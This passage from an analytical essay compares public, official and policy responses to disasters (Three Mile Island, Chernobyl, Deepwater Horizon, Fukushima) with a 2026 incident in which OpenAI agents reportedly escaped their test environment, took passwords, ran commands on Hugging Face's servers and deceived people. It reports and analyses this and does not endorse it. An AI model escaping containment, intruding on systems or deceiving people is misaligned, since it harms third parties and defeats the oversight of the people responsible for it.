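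The best comparison across July comes from Quinnipiac, which repeated its question about harm in September. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the share expecting more harm than good at 53 percent, two points lower than in March. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is:

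√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true change could therefore range from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. Concern may have risen slightly, but responses to this question showed no surge like the one after Three Mile Island. People may have become more worried about AI agents in particular without changing their view of AI in daily life.

The September poll also found that 52 percent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so, even after two months of news about agents breaking into computers. This doesn't necessarily mean that people excuse companies that blame misuse. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

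Other polls that autumn found similar unease. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that majorities saw risks in it. These figures alone can't show whether worry had grown since July.

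### Why a change in the polls proves little about a frame

If concern about AI had jumped in August, people might have been reacting to the attack itself, the critics, OpenAI's admissions or something unrelated, such as losing a job. Unchanged concern is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI's explanation might have reassured people who would otherwise have become alarmed. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who had heard about the attack but not the explanation.

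Opinion can also change a great deal without any such incident. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 1,241 people who answered in February or March and again between 16 June and 19 July, just before OpenAI's statement. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed, but across the full survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. If the second round had taken place in August, campaigners could easily have attributed the 12-point rise to the Hugging Face attack.

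A national average can also hide opposite changes within different groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 people who volunteered rather than being randomly selected. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest was 46 percent, almost the same as in late 2024, but it had fallen from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and risen from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Over the same period, the share of Americans who felt angry about AI grew from 19 to 30 percent. The survey ran from 5 July to 1 August, so some people answered before OpenAI's statement and some after it, and the published averages combine both groups.

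Even a poll question about a specific incident may leave out the company's explanation. In March and April 2026, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 people's spoken answers to questions about AI for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). One question stated that Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. About a third responded with outrage or disgust, and many blamed Musk. But the question named Musk and left out the users who had asked for the images, so it was close to a critic's account. The answers don't show how people would have reacted to xAI's claim that its users were responsible.

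### Message tests after the Hugging Face attack

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, deals directly with the Hugging Face attack. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part, then discuss it in a focus group. Engagious wanted to learn how conservative and liberal men and women responded to warnings about AI, and it presents its findings as guidance on how to win support for regulation.

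In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment, hacking others and deceiving people. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

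That is plausible, since a real event is harder to dismiss than a prediction from someone selling the product. But Engagious published no scores or sample sizes and didn't name a client. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, any of which could have helped. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction.

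Engagious tested an opposing script, but it promised better health, more food and a stronger economy, and many participants didn't believe it. A fairer test of OpenAI's position would have compared the story with the company's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on a test with their safeguards turned off. The second round also ended six days before OpenAI published its fuller and more self-critical account.

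Participants supported the proposed rules, such as compulsory incident reports, in the first round too, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. It therefore seems that the attack made the danger more believable but wasn't needed to win support for the rules. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank the Institute for Family Studies, also reports criticism of AI, in a survey of voters that didn't describe an accident. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created, and the two statements with the highest net agreement were critical of AI.

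Most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before they arrived, so OpenAI's explanation of it could hardly have reassured them. Many were horrified when they learned of it.

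## When advocates' explanations prevail

Officials took more notice of the Hugging Face attack than Engagious's focus groups had. As of early November 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Advocates can evidently get officials' attention without getting the public's, so it matters which they mean when they say an explanation has won.

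### Three kinds of success

People often confuse three outcomes:

- Official adoption: a court, regulator or inquiry accepts the advocates' account of the cause.
- Public belief: most people who know about the event come to accept that account.
- Lasting policy change: lawmakers, regulators or companies adopt a remedy that follows from the account, and keep it.

Advocates' explanation of a disaster can prevail in an official inquiry without prevailing in court or with the public. Japan's parliamentary commission called the Fukushima disaster "manmade", but an appeal court overturned an order that TEPCO's former directors pay damages. Public belief is the hardest to determine, because pollsters usually ask what people think of a technology and seldom ask who caused an accident. Someone who turned against nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have blamed its operator,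 Met Ed, or may simply have become afraid of reactors.

Policy change is also rarer than campaigners tend to expect. Boin and 't Hart point out that research doesn't support the common belief that crises bring reform, and cite a study that found disasters rarely change even disaster policy. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces 14 new studies, many of which found that governments responded symbolically or not much.

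### Which leaders survive a crisis

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell's comparison of 15 crises deals largely with whether politicians came through them undamaged. Four things seemed to matter:

- Outside causes: leaders got off more lightly if the cause seemed beyond their control than if critics could trace it to the government.
- Prior standing: leaders whom journalists and voters already respected had some credit to draw on.
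- Timing: leaders who had governed for a long time were more exposed, since they could hardly blame their predecessors. A nearby election gave voters an immediate chance to reward or punish them.
- Type of inquiry: leaders tended to do better when experts ran the main inquiry than when politicians did.

Two of the cases show how much can depend on the details. The Elbe flooded about five weeks before the 2002 German election, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who had been trailing in the polls, won narrowly. In March 2004, bombers attacked trains in Madrid three days before a Spanish election. The cause was clearly external, but the government kept blaming Basque separatists when the evidence pointed to Islamists, and the ruling party lost. Boin and his colleagues treated their patterns as hypotheses, and 15 such different cases can't support more than that.

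Some of this probably applies to companies. BP's standing was already poor when the Macondo well blew out, because an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers five years earlier. The pattern with expert inquiries applies less well. A government can appoint experts it expects to be gentle, whereas BP and Met Ed had no say in who sat on the presidential commissions that criticised them. In August 2026, OpenAI was closer to a government's position because it chose its own outside investigators.

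### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) studied sudden calamities that draw public and official attention to a problem, which political scientists call focusing events. Everyone learns of such an event at about the same time, so a company loses its usual advantage of handling the matter quietly with a few officials. But the attention doesn't last, so a group can use it if it already has members, friends in the legislature and a draft bill, while those who must first form a group will often be too late.

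The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 helped the organised groups make their case. Television viewers could see the oil and the dying seabirds, so nobody could plausibly deny the harm. After 14 years of deadlock over oil spill legislation, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The act made BP responsible for cleaning up its 2010 spill.

Birkland found that Three Mile Island produced less concrete results. Nobody could see the radiation, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had been fighting for years, so both had an explanation ready. Advocates gain less from being organised when their opponents are organised too. Birkland's contrast applies best to Congress, though, because the nuclear regulator and the industry changed operator training and control rooms without waiting for a new law.

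Attention to a disaster can even help advocates' opponents. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, found that after a mass shooting, legislators in the US state where it happened introduced 15 percent more firearm bills over the next year. The laws they passed depended on the party in power, and Republican legislatures tended to loosen gun rules.

### One accident, several countries

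Chernobyl is a good natural experiment because its fallout crossed much of Europe within days. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Protest surged only in West Germany. The few Dutch rallies drew a few dozen people.

West German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, also opposed the plant. The federal government said there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities contradicted it by closing playgrounds and forbidding people to eat fresh vegetables. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power, and hardly anyone challenged the official claim that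 the fallout had stopped at the border.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that public belief tends to follow policy. For eight countries, they compare poll results with the share of the nuclear power planned in 1974 that was running by 1988. In France, which built slightly more than it had planned, people who found the risks unacceptable outnumbered those who found nuclear power worthwhile by 2 percentage points in 1978, but supporters led by 3 points in 1987. In Denmark, which built none, opinion went from 3 points in favour to 49 against.

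Across all eight countries, the correlation between the share built and the anti-nuclear majority is about +0.3 for 1978 and about −0.8 for 1987. Early opinion therefore did little to predict what governments would build, but by 1987 opposition was generally weaker in countries that had built a larger share. Koopmans and Duyvendak think people stopped seeing nuclear power as a problem where they had no hope of stopping it.

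The sample is only eight countries, and the Chernobyl accident happened between the two polls. Italy also fits the argument badly, because its government closed its reactors after voters rejected nuclear power in a November 1987 referendum. Still, given these figures, advocates should not assume that they must win over the public before they can change anything. They also cannot count on public support being enough. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison of European countries, argues that neither public opposition nor large protests are sufficient to change nuclear policy.

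### Six conditions that might help

Each of the six conditions below has at least one counterexample, a case in which advocates met the condition and failed, or succeeded without it.

Documents that contradicted the company's account helped its critics at Three Mile Island, where the Davis-Besse memo undermined the claim that the operators alone were at fault. They were not enough in the Fukushima case, where the Tokyo High Court ruled for TEPCO's former directors despite the engineers' 2008 warning. Even when a document proves what managers knew, people can still dispute what the managers should have done about it.

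Outside scientists discredited the official figure for BP's oil flow once they had video from which to measure it. But evidence that a company doesn't control supports whichever side is right, which may not be the advocates. The UK Information Commissioner's staff searched Cambridge Analytica's computers and found little to support critics' claim that the firm had mastered mass persuasion.

The Kemeny Commission used its power to compel evidence to question Karrasch about the neglected memo. The commission on BP's spill lacked that power but still adopted much of the advocates' explanation. It may have had less need for subpoenas because BP, Transocean and Halliburton were eager to incriminate one another.

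Identifiable victims helped the advocates in the Character.AI cases. Bereaved parents gave judges and reporters a particular child to think about, and the company later barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Yet Bhopal's victims got far less than one would expect for a disaster that harmed thousands. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, and no court has convicted the American parent company over the deaths. Most of the victims were poor and lived far from the parent company's regulators and shareholders.

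The West German protests after Chernobyl are the best evidence that it helps to have an advocacy network with a prepared explanation. Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima also built on a movement that dated from the mid-1970s, as the college thesis *Atomkraft Nein Danke* describes. The Dutch movement had largely collapsed by 1986, but it still got a result because the government was facing an election and quickly postponed its decision on new nuclear stations.

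Finally, advocates need a remedy that someone can carry out. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress could return to bills it had been arguing over for years. Breaking up the offshore regulator after BP's spill was just as practical, and the government did it within 18 months. But feasibility seems to help advocates win a reform more than it helps them keep one, since the government put leasing and safety back together in 2026.

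### The cases compared

The entries below are rough judgments. "Advocates' explanation" means the one that puts the main responsibility on the company, its managers or the design of its system.

| | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | Chernobyl | Deepwater Horizon | Cambridge Analytica | Fukushima | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory documents | Yes | Some | Yes, secret for years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
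| Outside measurements | Yes | Few | Of radiation only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Some | Not for outsiders | Some | Yes | Yes | Starting |
| Identifiable victims | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | One company |
| Prepared network | Yes | No | Abroad only | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes, but divided |
| Feasible remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official adoption | Mostly | Partly | Yes, by 1992 | Yes | Mostly | Split | Too early |
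| Public belief | Probably | Unclear | Varied by country | Probably, about BP | Probably | Probably | Too early |
| Lasting policy change | Yes | Mostly abroad | Yes, to the reactors | Partly reversed | Limited | Partial | Too early |

A disaster can lead to policy change outside the country where it happened. In 1986, after Bhopal and a smaller leak at Union Carbide's own plant in West Virginia, the US Congress required companies to tell emergency services and neighbours about dangerous chemicals at their plants.

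The table can't show which conditions matter most. Every case had a feasible remedy, so that condition can't explain why some advocates did better than others. Even if each of the six conditions were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and only six of these disputes are old enough to judge.

### The trouble with famous disasters

These cases are included because they became famous, which may be partly because advocates succeeded. Koopmans and Duyvendak warn against studying only the nuclear accidents that caused protest. They mention accidents that got little attention at the time, including major leaks at Windscale in Britain and the contamination of a huge area in the Urals.

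Studying only famous accidents can make embarrassing company documents seem more important to reform than they are. Suppose that these documents have no effect on policy, but that an accident becomes famous only if journalists find them. Someone who studied the famous accidents would find embarrassing documents in every one that led to reform, and might conclude that reform depends on them. A disaster's fame can also lead to the discovery of documents, because famous disasters get large inquiries.

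Researchers can avoid some of this by comparing how several countries responded to the same accident, as Koopmans and Duyvendak did, or by counting every event of a certain kind, as Luca and colleagues tried to do. Nobody has yet done either properly for AI incidents.

### What is different about AI

AI developers hold most of the logs, the training records and the models themselves. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's first statement, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, was still asking the company to share "far more details". The developers' control of the evidence makes it harder for officials to adopt advocates' explanations, because outsiders can't film an AI agent's reasoning the way BP's robots filmed the leaking pipe. But that control stops protecting a developer once a court or regulator gets the same access,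 because investigators can then test explanations by rerunning parts of the incident, which no one could do with the Macondo blowout. Anthropic reran parts of its agents' break-ins many times and had to withdraw its first explanation.

The victims of the Hugging Face attack are less sympathetic than those of most disasters. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the attack's immediate consequences were limited and that a similar attack on a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Advocates who worry about chatbots can point to particular children who died, but those who worry about agents mostly have to ask people to imagine a worse event, as nuclear power's critics did after Three Mile Island.

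More unusually, advocates disagree about what to blame. One camp, which includes the former OpenAI engineer Heidy Khlaaf, blames the company. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the researcher Johannes Klingebiel says that the word "rogue" lets a company blame its model for a badly run experiment. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour will supply OpenAI with its defence.

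The other camp thinks the technology itself is the danger. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, expected the attack to make American security officials more eager for controls on AI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told KQED it was fair to call the event "scary".

Each camp can damage the other's case. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, accuses the alarmed commentators of accepting the industry's own story and says the agents weren't really "hacking". The latter claim goes too far, since the agents took passwords and ran commands on another company's servers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it "ridiculous" to think the attack was a marketing stunt. OpenAI can quote one set of critics to argue that the danger is exaggerated,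 and the other to argue that the whole industry faces the same problem.

The split does not necessarily prevent critics from prevailing. After Three Mile Island, some critics said the company couldn't be trusted and others said the technology was out of control, and both ideas featured prominently in the news. The two AI camps could also support many of the same measures, including compulsory incident reports and investigators with subpoena powers. They will find it harder to agree on whether to halt development, and incompatible demands give lawmakers an easy excuse to do nothing. The Next Web reported that people were using the attack to argue both for a slowdown and for open models, which anyone can download and run.

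Some developers also ask for stricter rules. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a government agency should license powerful models, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. By contrast, the oil industry's main trade association disputed in January 2011 that it had an industry-wide problem. Support from developers could make AI politics less polarised than Birkland found nuclear politics to be, because a divided industry is worse at blocking laws.

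But a company gives up very little by supporting regulation in general. Klonick observed in Lawfare that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for regulation in response to the attack itself. Developers who help write a law can also leave out whatever would hurt them most, such as liability for damage to outsiders. Advocates can better judge a developer's support by asking whether its preferred rule would have made it stop its own tests before something went wrong.
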